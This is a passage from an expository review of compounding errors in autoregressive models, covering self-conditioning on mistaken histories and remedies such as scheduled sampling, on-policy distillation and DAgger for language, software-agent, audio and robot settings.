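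They found that the loss on held-out text had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on real prefixes, but only 0.40 with the average error on generated prefixes. A developer who checks only the held-out loss could therefore miss the accumulation of errors during generation.

Using a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the expert weakens the result. The expert also learned from human-written text, so some of the error measured on garbled prefixes may be its own rather than the tested model's. Some may also reflect a difference in style, since the tested model, unlike the expert, was not fine-tuned on Wikipedia.

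### How two studies of the same problem came to disagree

Text length explains part of the disagreement. The experiments by He and colleagues mainly used pure sampling, for which Arora and colleagues found an excess of 39% in texts of up to 500 tokens. If that excess grew linearly with length, it would be only about 5% after 60 tokens.

The measures also treat large errors differently. Suppose the expert gives each of two tokens a probability of 50%. If the model gives them 5% and 95%, the KL divergence is 0.83 nats and the total variation distance is 0.45. If the model gives them 0.05% and 99.95%, the KL divergence rises to 3.1 nats, but the total variation distance rises only to 0.50. A model caught in a loop also puts almost all its probability on one token. A few extreme cases could therefore dominate the average KL divergence measured by Arora and colleagues, but not the averages reported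 by He and colleagues, who used distances with an upper limit.

Decoding also matters, because greedy decoding and beam search lead a model to prefixes that people and ordinary sampling would rarely produce. The two sets of findings are compatible because drift that hardly shows in a paragraph may still be noticeable over a page, especially with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

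### Wrong answers in the history

The models in these studies were tiny by present standards and were trained only to predict text. Current models hold conversations, reason before they answer and carry out long tasks, so recent experiments test for errors in answers rather than odd wording.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which every step is easy. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge and no planning.

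Researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

A constant error rate of 4.5% per turn could produce that result. But the researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure fell as the conversation went on, so the error rate was rising.

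The rise in errors could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To tell which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still lower than at the start, but it fell less in larger models. Three models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect.

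Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The effect was no weaker in larger models and even seemed to get stronger with size. Sinha and colleagues call it self-conditioning and suggest that it is a side effect of in-context learning. A history full of mistakes is evidence that the writer makes mistakes, so a model trained to predict text will continue with more of them. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own choices as evidence about an expert.

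An earlier example is the 2023 work of Muru Zhang and colleagues on snowballing hallucinations. After giving a wrong answer, a model supported it with further false statements, many of which it could identify as false when asked about them separately.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in some models. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the answers in the history was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. The second is that the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers.

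Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step, with earlier steps kept in the history, still did worse when those steps contained errors. Telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, because the checks used up space and introduced new arithmetic errors. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. So generating a long series of steps does not by itself make a model fail.

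The experiment is strong evidence that errors in a history can cause further errors, since the researchers set the error rate. It shows less clearly how much of the decline in an ordinary run has this cause, because a model that rarely errs will rarely read its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These judgments were subjective, and they did not cover successful runs.

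### Newer models and repeated mistakes

Commercial models also do worse after wrong answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same question several times, inserting wrong answers as the model's earlier replies without pointing out the mistakes. On 43 problems about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 37%. On programming problems that each model had already failed once, it fell by 36% after five wrong replies.

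Gemini's accuracy on the shape problems fell too, even though it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning, but the tasks differ. Each turn of the running sum has a new answer, whereas in the experiments of Nam and colleagues the history already contains an answer to the question the model must solve, so the model can copy it.

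Copying was common in the seven small open models they also tested. After ten wrong replies, between 75% and 99% of these models' wrong answers to difficult science questions matched the inserted one. In three of the models, average accuracy across six benchmarks fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong reply and by 24% to 62% after five. These results are good evidence of feedback, but copying an old answer is a narrower fault than becoming less accurate in general.

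Agents built on small models similarly tend to repeat a call that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires: Why Small Language Model Agents Repeat the Call They Just Watched Fail* (2026) separates the effect of the failed command's wording from that of the error message. Deleting the failed attempt from the context would remove the text the agent might copy, but also the information about what went wrong.

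Other evidence shows that models often recover from errors in their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, changed one step to make it wrong, and had the model continue from there without any hint of the change. About 45% of the continuations reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and 27% explicitly corrected it. The remaining 28% carried the error through to a wrong answer.

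These figures come from a language model's judgments of the continuations. Simple sorting rules had put the share of wrong answers at 43%, so the exact recovery rate depends on the method. By either method, a single wrong step usually did not lead to a wrong answer. LeCun's formula assumes that no error is recoverable, so it would fit these chains only if it left out most of their mistakes.

### Audio tokens and market messages

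Researchers can measure errors in sequences other than text without relying on anyone's opinion of the writing. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to remove noise from speech. A model reads the tokens of a noisy recording and generates the tokens of a clean one, step by step. A speech recogniser then transcribes the result, and the word error rate measures how much this transcript differs from that of the clean original.

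The researchers compared the models' output when the models were given the correct preceding tokens, as in teacher forcing, with their output when they were given tokens they had generated themselves.

| Type of audio token | Word error rate, correct prefix | Word error rate, own output |
|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3% | 37.5% |
| EnCodec with a different sound generator | 15.8% | 32.8% |
| DAC | 27.3% | 56.0% |
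| WavLM | 20.8% | 27.7% |

The error rate roughly doubled for the first three types, which suggests much more harm than He and colleagues found in text. Della Libera and colleagues point out that the EnCodec and DAC models predict several tokens at each step, so at least one is more likely to be wrong. If each of four tokens has a 5% chance of being wrong, 19% of steps will contain an error. WavLM, which uses one token per step, had the smallest increase.

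The comparison probably overstates the drift. A correct prefix gives the model information about the clean recording that it cannot have in actual use, so part of the gap would remain even if the model's mistakes never led to others. The figures are also totals for whole recordings, so they cannot show whether the gap widened as a recording went on.

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) reports results by position in the sequence for simulated stock trading. The model has 78.5 million parameters and was trained on the stream of orders for Google shares. Each message, such as a new order or a cancellation, takes 26 tokens. From each of 4,096 starting points in early 2026, the model read 500 real messages and then wrote 500 more, or 13,000 tokens.

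At each position, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the distributions of token values in the real and generated continuations. They divided it by the entropy of the real data to make positions of different difficulty comparable. The divergence was 3.1 times as large over the last 25 messages as over the first 25. The same measure stayed flat when they compared real data with other real data.

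This is the clearest evidence here of drift that grows with length under ordinary sampling. The control stayed flat, so the growth is unlikely to be an artefact of the measure, and the starting points were spread over 28 trading days. But the growth was modest. If divergence had risen in proportion to position, it would have been about 39 times as large at the end as at the beginning. Bismuth and colleagues also reduced the growth to 2.3 times with another form of training, while more training of the original kind made little difference to how quickly error accumulated.

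However, divergence can grow even when the model's predictions do not get worse. Suppose a real market goes from calm to busy with a probability of 1% per message and back with a probability of 20%, so it is busy 4.8% of the time. A model has learned the correct probability of returning to calm but puts the probability of becoming busy at 2%. Starting from real data, its simulated market is busy 5.7% of the time after one message and 9.1% in the long run. The difference from the real market grows more than fourfold because the same small mistake at every step accumulates in the state of the market, without making new errors more likely.

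### Separating the causes of a decline

Even for the latest models, it is easy to plot performance against length but hard to interpret the result. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes in several stages. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. The score declined much less when the model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. Such a decline could result from harder scenes, longer programs or the model's earlier mistakes.

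Errors can lengthen a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If researchers plot success against the number of operations, long runs will look unreliable partly because errors made them long. A fair comparison uses the number of steps the task requires.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how later steps can be harder even when every step looks the same. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records in a row while reading its own earlier answers. For each record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. Its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

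This rise does not show that earlier mistakes caused later ones. The late mistakes included missed repeats from 150 or 300 steps back, which could occur only late in the run. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed it no more often in the second half than in the first. Most of the other late mistakes were false alarms about new codes, which may have become more likely as the number of old codes grew.

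The running count behaved differently. The model made no mistakes in 8,000 steps when left alone. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still wrong by 10 about 20 steps later. When each new message included a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

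Whether this is one error or many depends on the scoring. Every later total is wrong, but each is correct given the one before it. Sinha and colleagues check each update against the previous total, and by that method the model made no new mistakes. A test should report the accuracy of both the totals and the updates, because a wrong total, such as a bank balance, matters even if every later update is correct.

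*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes a general procedure. Researchers first divide a task into stages and measure how well the model performs each one from a suitable starting point. They use these results to predict its success on the whole task, then compare the prediction with complete, uninterrupted runs. Finally, to find the cause of any difference, they change the history, the available information or the chances to recover, one at a time.

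To measure drift, we can compare the same model's error rates at the same position with different histories. Suppose its error rate is 1% at step 10. At step 400, it is 3% with a fully correct history and 4% with the model's own output as history. Two of the three percentage points of increase come from the later position, including the longer context, and one comes from the model's own earlier output.

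Runs with early mistakes may also have more mistakes later because their problems are harder. To rule this out, researchers can copy a run immediately after a mistake the model made on its own, correct the mistake in one copy, and continue both copies many times. The difference between their later error rates is the effect of that mistake, and the number of steps until the difference disappears is how long the model takes to recover.

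## Does training on the model's own output cure the drift?

If a model makes mistakes because its own output differs from its training data, an obvious remedy is to train it on that output. Researchers have tried versions of this since 2015, and many got better results. This does not prove that drift was the problem, because these methods usually change both the prefixes the model trains on and the feedback it receives. Feedback from a stronger teacher or a reward for correct answers could improve a model that had never drifted.

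### Scheduled sampling

An early method for text, scheduled sampling, keeps the recorded words as targets but sometimes puts the model's own words into the prefix. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained models in this way:

1. The model predicts the next word from the prefix so far. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the recorded word.
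2. The training program flips a weighted coin. On heads it appends the recorded word to the prefix, and on tails it appends a word drawn from the model's prediction.
3. The program moves to the next position, where the target is again the recorded word.

An untrained model's words are nearly random, so the coin favours recorded words at first and shifts towards the model's words as training goes on. In one of the schedules, the chance of keeping the recorded word after i updates is

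c = k / (k + eⁱᐟᵏ)

With k = 1,000, this chance starts at 99.9%, reaches 50% after about 6,900 updates and falls to 4% after 10,000.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on writing captions for photographs. Both scores in the table measure how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote.

| Words in the training prefix | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded words only | 28.8 | 89.5 |
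| Recorded words, increasingly replaced by the model's own | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Recorded words, increasingly replaced by random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| The model's own words only, from the start | 11.2 | 49.7 |

The method helped Bengio and colleagues win a captioning competition in 2015. The row with random words is a control, because random words damage the prefix without resembling the model's typical mistakes. Training with them produced about a fifth of the method's gain on one score and half on the other, so some of the benefit came from practice with damaged prefixes of any kind.

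Scheduled sampling also raised accuracy from 86.5 to 88.1 in parsing, where the model writes out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Because the training set had only 40,000 sentences, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the gain came from reduced drift or merely from reduced overfitting.

Scheduled sampling hardly slowed training for the recurrent networks it was first tested on, because they read one word at a time anyway. It suits Transformers less well. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the program cannot choose a word for the prefix until it has chosen all the words before it, so training can no longer compute the loss at every position at once.

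### The wrong target for the prefix

Scheduled sampling replaces some of the prefix with the model's own output but keeps the original next token as the target. Huszár showed that this makes the objective inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the model with the lowest loss does not match the data distribution.

Suppose half of the training sequences are "New York" and half are "San Francisco", and training always puts the model's own first word in the prefix. If the training sequence is "New York" and the model samples "San", the target for the second word is still "York". Because the model samples its first word independently of the training sequence, "York" and "Francisco" are equally common targets after either first word. The model therefore minimizes its loss by giving each a 50% probability, and half of its output will be "San York" or "New Francisco".

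If the program keeps the recorded first word with probability c, the prediction with the lowest loss is

Q(Francisco | San) = c + (1 − c)/2

This is 100% under teacher forcing, where c is 1, and 75% when c is one half. As c approaches zero, the best model for sequences of any length predicts each word from its position alone. Its mistakes can't lead to further mistakes, but only because its predictions don't depend on earlier words.

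Huszár guessed that the captioning results improved partly through luck and because training had stopped well before reaching the lowest loss. His analysis could also explain why the model trained only on its own words did so badly, though Bengio and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning from poor prefixes.

The objection does not apply when the input alone determines every target. In the speech recognition task that Bengio and colleagues also tried, each label describes one slice of the recording and stays correct whatever labels come before it. Similarly, in the handwriting test where DAgger helped, the image determines the correct letter. In open-ended text, the right continuation depends on the prefix, so a model that trains on its own prefixes needs new feedback for each one.

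A score for the finished sequence can provide that feedback. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2016), the model writes a whole sequence, a program scores it, and training raises the probability of sequences that score well. In the two-word example, a program could award 1 point for a real city and 0 for anything else. "San York" would score 0, and the model would learn to write "Francisco" after "San". But a model that always wrote "New York" would also score 1, so the reward does not preserve the variety of the data. A single score also doesn't identify which word in a 500-word sequence was wrong.

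### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token the student writes, because the teacher model's probabilities are the target at each position.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, state the objective in a form that includes ordinary distillation. Let P be the teacher, Q the student and D a divergence between two next-token distributions. For a response y of H tokens, the average disagreement is

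d(y) = (1/H) × Σₜ D( P(· | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

and the training loss is

(1 − λ) × average of d(y) over recorded responses + λ × average of d(y) over the student's responses

The number λ is the fraction of training responses that the student writes. At λ = 0, training is ordinary distillation on a fixed set of texts, and at λ = 1 it is fully on-policy. Changing λ changes which prefixes the student trains on, but not the feedback it gets at each prefix.

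In the earlier typing-error example, raising λ from 0 to 1 would increase the error's share of the discrepancy from 5% to 50%, so the updates would focus much more on correcting the predictions that follow the error.

Agarwal and colleagues took the idea from DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert labels the states it reaches. Their version differs from DAgger in three ways. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible token instead of one recommended action. New responses replace old ones, whereas DAgger keeps all its earlier data. Labeling is also much less work for the expert, because a teacher model can compute its probabilities for a finished response in a single pass, while the smaller student handles the slower step of generating it.

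The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. All the students had already been fine-tuned on the task. On-policy distillation improved them more than the usual distillation methods did. Averaged over the three sizes, the improvement was 2.1 times as large on summarisation, 1.7 times as large on translation and 1.9 times as large on arithmetic problems.

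For summarisation and arithmetic, the on-policy and standard methods used the same teacher and divergence and differed mainly in the source of the responses. This is fairly good evidence that the student's own prefixes matter. Another possible explanation is that a student that keeps writing new responses trains on more varied text than a fixed dataset contains.

### Cheaper than reinforcement learning

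Thinking Machines (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, describes a simpler version that scores only the token the student actually wrote:

score = ln P(token | prefix) − ln Q(token | prefix)

If the student gave the token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 2%, the score is −3.0 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 60%, the score is +0.4 and training makes it more likely. The average score over the student's choices is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Each token's score ignores its effect on later tokens, but Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that accounting for this effect did not improve results.

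In one example, a small student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, although the ice would have melted and the answer is zero. The larger teacher model gives low scores to the tokens that begin the misguided steps, but it does not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the text before it. The feedback therefore falls mostly on the places where the student began to diverge from what the teacher would have written.

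Thinking Machines compared two ways of raising an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 60% to 70%. The model had reached 60% through fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with answers from a stronger model. The company extrapolated from that trend and estimated that fine-tuning would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On-policy distillation reached 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It used a ninth of the computation estimated for fine-tuning if the answers already existed, and a thirtieth if a teacher model had to generate them. Both ratios depend on the estimate of 2 million prompts.

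The Qwen team had measured a similar reduction in compute compared with reinforcement learning. Starting from 55.0% on the same competition, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

The Qwen comparison is evidence that detailed feedback helps, not that drift is important, because both methods train on text the student writes. The comparison with fine-tuning changes the feedback as well as the prefixes. Fine-tuning raises the probability of tokens that another model wrote, while on-policy distillation scores tokens that the student wrote.

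### Letting an expert take over

Software agents are a harder test, because their own actions change the files and messages they see next. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) first checked that such agents drift. They converted each run's history into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared the students' runs with those of the expert they had learned from. The distance between them grew sharply from about turn 10 to turn 30 and more slowly after that. Lauffer notes in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that a run can also diverge without any mistake, because the student approaches the problem differently.

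Their method, which they developed at the data company Scale AI, works as follows:

1. The student starts work on a software bug.
2. At a random turn, up to the thirtieth, the expert takes over with the student's full history and finishes the task.
3. If the result fails the tests for that bug, the program discards the run.
4. The student then trains on the expert's turns only.

In standard DAgger, the expert would supply one action at each turn. A test can show whether a finished run fixed the bug, but not whether any single action was right.

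Lauffer and colleagues trained a student model with 32 billion parameters, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert. They measured the share of tasks the student solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Additional training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 runs by the expert alone | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
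| The same corrected method, also training on the student's own turns | 31.8% |
| The same corrected method, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Replacing about half of the expert's runs with corrected ones helped more than adding further expert runs. In a smaller experiment, later takeovers seemed slightly better than early ones (32.6% against 31.0%), but the difference was only eight tasks.

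Runs that the student completed alone were much worse training data. They gave the 7-billion-parameter student little or no improvement and made the larger student considerably worse, even though the training set included only runs that had passed the tests. The same problem appears within the corrected runs, where training on the student's turns as well as the expert's removed almost all of the benefit (fifth row of the table). Training on a model's own prefixes can therefore help even when using its own actions as targets does harm.

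Repetition was one cause. Some students reread the same files many times but eventually fixed an easy bug. The log loss counts each of these nearly identical turns, so a single bad run can have a large influence. In the larger student's data, only 3.6% of runs were this repetitive, but removing them raised the share of tasks solved by 3.6 percentage points.

### DAgger for software agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies something closer to the original algorithm. Either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act at each turn, and the teacher is chosen less often as training proceeds. The student is trained to match the teacher's choice at every turn.

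They trained students of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and tested them on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
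| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat the strongest standard method, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 percentage points (about 18 tasks) in one comparison and 3.6 points (about 17 tasks) in the other. It needs only the teacher's actions, so it would work with a commercial model whose probabilities are unavailable.

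Mixing in the teacher's turns helped most early in training. After 3,000 training examples, the smaller student solved 20 of 100 test tasks with DAgger and 13 with on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues explain that a weak student working alone soon gets stuck, so the teacher's feedback goes to hopeless situations. If they are right, the best training data for a weak student are not fully on-policy.

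They also measured the reverse KL divergence between the smaller student and the teacher in situations the student reached by itself. Fine-tuning on the teacher's runs first reduced it from about 0.27 to 0.10, but it rose to 0.126 with further training. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The student trained with DAgger therefore drifted less from the teacher, as well as solving more tasks.

### What a pass or fail can teach

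Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own states, so it should reduce drift too, but its feedback is much sparser than that of on-policy distillation. A reward for a correct answer supplies one number for the whole response, whether it has 100 tokens or 10,000, while on-policy distillation supplies a number for each token.

Many current systems use group-based methods such as GRPO, which compare several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, the comparison gives no signal. A student that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. This may partly explain why GRPO barely improved the students of Li and colleagues. But they also used only 293 tasks for GRPO, compared with 2,338 for the other methods, so their table doesn't show how well GRPO would have done with equal data.

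A reward needs no teacher, so the student can become better than any available model. Because it depends on the outcome, it can also favour a response that recovers from a mistake, which a token-by-token score may not. The Qwen3 models that showed no self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. However, a reward can reinforce bad habits that happen to accompany success, like the repeated file reading that Lauffer and colleagues had to filter out.

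Developers can also combine a reward with distillation from a teacher model. Agarwal and colleagues propose maximising a weighted sum of the reward and the negative divergence of the student from the teacher. This is easy to do because both terms need only the student's own responses.

### Changing only the prefixes

*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of whether the states themselves matter. Its model retrieves passages rather than writing text, and it works on questions that need several documents, such as one about the birthplace of a film's director. At each step, the model reads the question and the passages it has found so far, then picks the next passage from a collection.

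A wrong passage stays in the history for all later steps. On questions that need four passages, 70% of the histories contained a wrong one by the third step. The correct target is still always known, because it is the first required passage the model has not yet found. This avoids Huszár's objection, since the target fits the history even after a mistake.

Qiu and colleagues compared training on correct histories with training on an equal mixture of correct histories and the model's own. Both methods used the same network, loss, rule for choosing targets and number of examples. With the mixture, the share of questions for which the model's top five results included every required passage rose from 44.6% to 50.5%.

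They then gave both models the same histories and checked how often each one picked a required passage next.

| Wrong passages in the history | Trained on correct histories | Trained partly on its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 29.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came after mistakes, as we would expect if the training had reduced drift. Harder questions also lead to more mistakes, so the researchers separated the two effects by deleting the wrong passages from these histories and testing the models again. The deletion raised the first model's success from 20.8% to 32.1%, but the second model's only from 33.1% to 35.3%. The mistakes themselves had therefore lowered the first model's success by 11.3 percentage points and the second's by only 2.2. Both models still did far worse than on histories that had been correct from the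 start, because the questions were harder.

Other versions of the training data showed what kind of history helps.

| Half of the training histories | Questions with all passages found |
|---|---|
| Correct | 44.6% |
| Correct, with wrong passages inserted artificially | 47.9% |
| The model's own, collected once | 48.4% |
| The model's own, collected again in every round | 50.5% |

Artificial mistakes gave about half of the benefit, much as random words did in scheduled sampling. Most of the rest came from collecting new histories as the model changed. Drawing a new sample from the old collection in every round did not help, so greater variety does not explain the result. These comparisons used one training run each, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. A search model chooses from a limited set of passages, so these effects may differ in size for models that generate text.

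The evidence from text generators is less tightly controlled, but it includes a visible symptom of drift, responses that end in repetitive loops. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose weights had been compressed to fewer than three bits each. Ordinary distillation on fixed text largely restored the models' short answers, but not their long ones. On 200 competition-style mathematics problems, 70% of one small model's responses ended in a loop, compared with 12% for the uncompressed original. After on-policy distillation, the figure was 17%, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original's 27.2%. However, 53% of the responses still hit the length limit before finishing, compared with 27% for the original.

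Chen and colleagues also continued the ordinary distillation with the same prompts and the same number of updates. The on-policy version did better in all 16 comparisons. In one, it solved 45.6% of mathematics problems, compared with 23.2% for ordinary distillation. But it also received rewards for correct answers and used the reverse KL divergence, so the prefixes alone may not explain its lead.

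The table sorts the main comparisons by what they changed.

| Comparison | Different prefixes? | Different feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues: correct histories or the model's own | Yes | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues: recorded or student-written summaries | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues: fine-tuning or DAgger | Yes | Slightly, since only the fine-tuning data had to pass tests |
| Chen and colleagues: continued or on-policy distillation | Yes | Yes |
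| Thinking Machines: fine-tuning or on-policy distillation | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen team: reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation | No, both use the student's own | Yes |
| Lauffer and colleagues: training on the student's turns or leaving them out | No | Yes |

Training on the learner's own states does better in the first three comparisons. The last two show that the feedback given on those states can matter as much as which states are used.

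### Teachers on unfamiliar ground

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher can continue well from whatever the student has written. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this by having a teacher take over from a much smaller student partway through mathematics problems. The longer the student's text, the less often the teacher reached the right answer, and its accuracy soon fell towards the student's. The text may have been unfamiliar to the teacher or contained errors that were hard to undo. In either case, the teacher's feedback was less useful late in a response.

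Training results followed the same pattern. A student scored on only the first 30% of each response learned about as much as one scored on all of it, while a student scored on only the last 30% learned almost nothing. Later tokens were therefore given less weight as the disagreement between student and teacher built up, which raised a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 42.4% to 49.3% after ten updates. By the end of training the advantage had shrunk to 1.7 percentage points, so the change mainly made learning faster.

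In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call the teacher's difficulty "reversed exposure bias", because the teacher, rather than the student, now reads unfamiliar prefixes. They found that the teacher's predictions on student-written text moved further from its predictions on its own text as responses grew longer. They also point out that the teacher usually gives the student's tokens a lower probability than the student does, but this is weaker evidence, because a good teacher should give low probabilities to a poor student's mistakes.

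One remedy lets the student model generate text until the teacher model assigns too low a probability to one of its steps. The threshold is more lenient where the teacher's predictions are uncertain, since several continuations may then be reasonable. The program goes back to the last step before the error, and the teacher generates a correct solution from there. The training text keeps the student's faulty steps and adds the teacher's correction after them, so the student trains on an example of recovery. This improved average reasoning scores by about 3%.

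A low reverse KL divergence is a reliable sign that the teacher approves of the student's behaviour only where the teacher's own predictions are sound. Thinking Machines calls the divergence "unhackable" because, in its view, a low value always means the teacher approves. But in the degenerate responses that Piskorz and colleagues observed, the divergence was low because both models were predicting almost at random. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues consider it still unclear when the teacher's signal helps and when it harms.

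### The price of sampling, and a cheaper rival

In practice, on-policy training follows a first stage of imitation, because a student can't receive feedback on a kind of answer it never produces. Thinking Machines and Agarwal et al. both start from students that have already learned from recorded text. The compressed models of Chen et al. also needed this first stage, since almost none of them solved a single problem before ordinary distillation.

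On-policy training also takes more computing time per example, because the student must write each response token by token. For one 4-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues report 820 GPU hours for 6,400 updates of ordinary distillation and 57 GPU hours for 260 on-policy updates. Allowing for the number of sequences in each update, an on-policy sequence took roughly 20 to 40 times as much computing time. The on-policy stage still took less time in total because it needed far fewer sequences.

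Some methods reduce drift without any text from the student. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) trained students only on text written by a teacher, using both soft labels (the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities) and hard labels (the single token the teacher wrote). Adding hard labels made the students fit the teacher slightly worse on the teacher's text but better on their own, which narrowed the gap between the two.

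The proposed explanation is that some tokens must be exactly right, such as a plus or minus sign in a calculation, while others allow many good choices. Hard labels help with the first kind by concentrating the student's probability on one token, and soft labels help with the second by preserving variety. With unlimited data and a student that could fit the teacher perfectly, both would give the same result under the forward KL divergence. Any benefit from the choice of labels must therefore depend on limited data or a student that cannot fit the teacher perfectly.

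Across seven pairs of teachers and students, the mixture outperformed the on-policy methods tested and cost 9.7 times less to train, so on-policy training is not the only way to reduce drift. Hard labels make a student less likely to leave the teacher's path, and training on the student's own prefixes improves what it does after leaving, so a developer could reasonably use both.

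## Drift in robot control and video generation

The guarantees for discrete actions depend on how often a learner exactly matches the expert's action. A language model can often do this because it picks from a fixed list of tokens. A robot's action is a set of real numbers, such as joint angles or motor forces, and a learned policy almost never reproduces them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that this difference can make compounding error far worse.

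They consider an expert that turns a number between 0 and 1 into an action and gives similar actions for similar numbers. From n recorded examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action, so 1,000 examples reduce the error to about 0.001. But in the worst case, its chance of matching the action exactly is still zero. Ross and Bagnell's bound then holds but doesn't limit the loss, because its error rate ε is 1, which allows failure at every step. The same is true of Foster and colleagues' bound, because the squared Hellinger distance it uses is at its maximum of 2.

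Rounding actions to a grid would make exact agreement possible, but it also introduces a small error. The harm from that error depends on how the robot and its surroundings respond.

### How a small deviation grows or fades

Suppose a robot starts 0.001 away from the expert's path, and each step multiplies this deviation by 1.1. After t steps the deviation is 0.001 × 1.1ᵗ, which passes 1 after 73 steps. Starting with a deviation ten times smaller delays this by only 24 steps. If each step multiplies the deviation by 0.9 instead, it is close to zero after 73 steps.

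A learned policy also makes new errors as it runs. The table compares a single error of 0.001 with a new error of that size at every step.

| Each step multiplies the deviation by | After 73 steps, one error | After 73 steps, an error at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0000005 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.073 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 10.5 |

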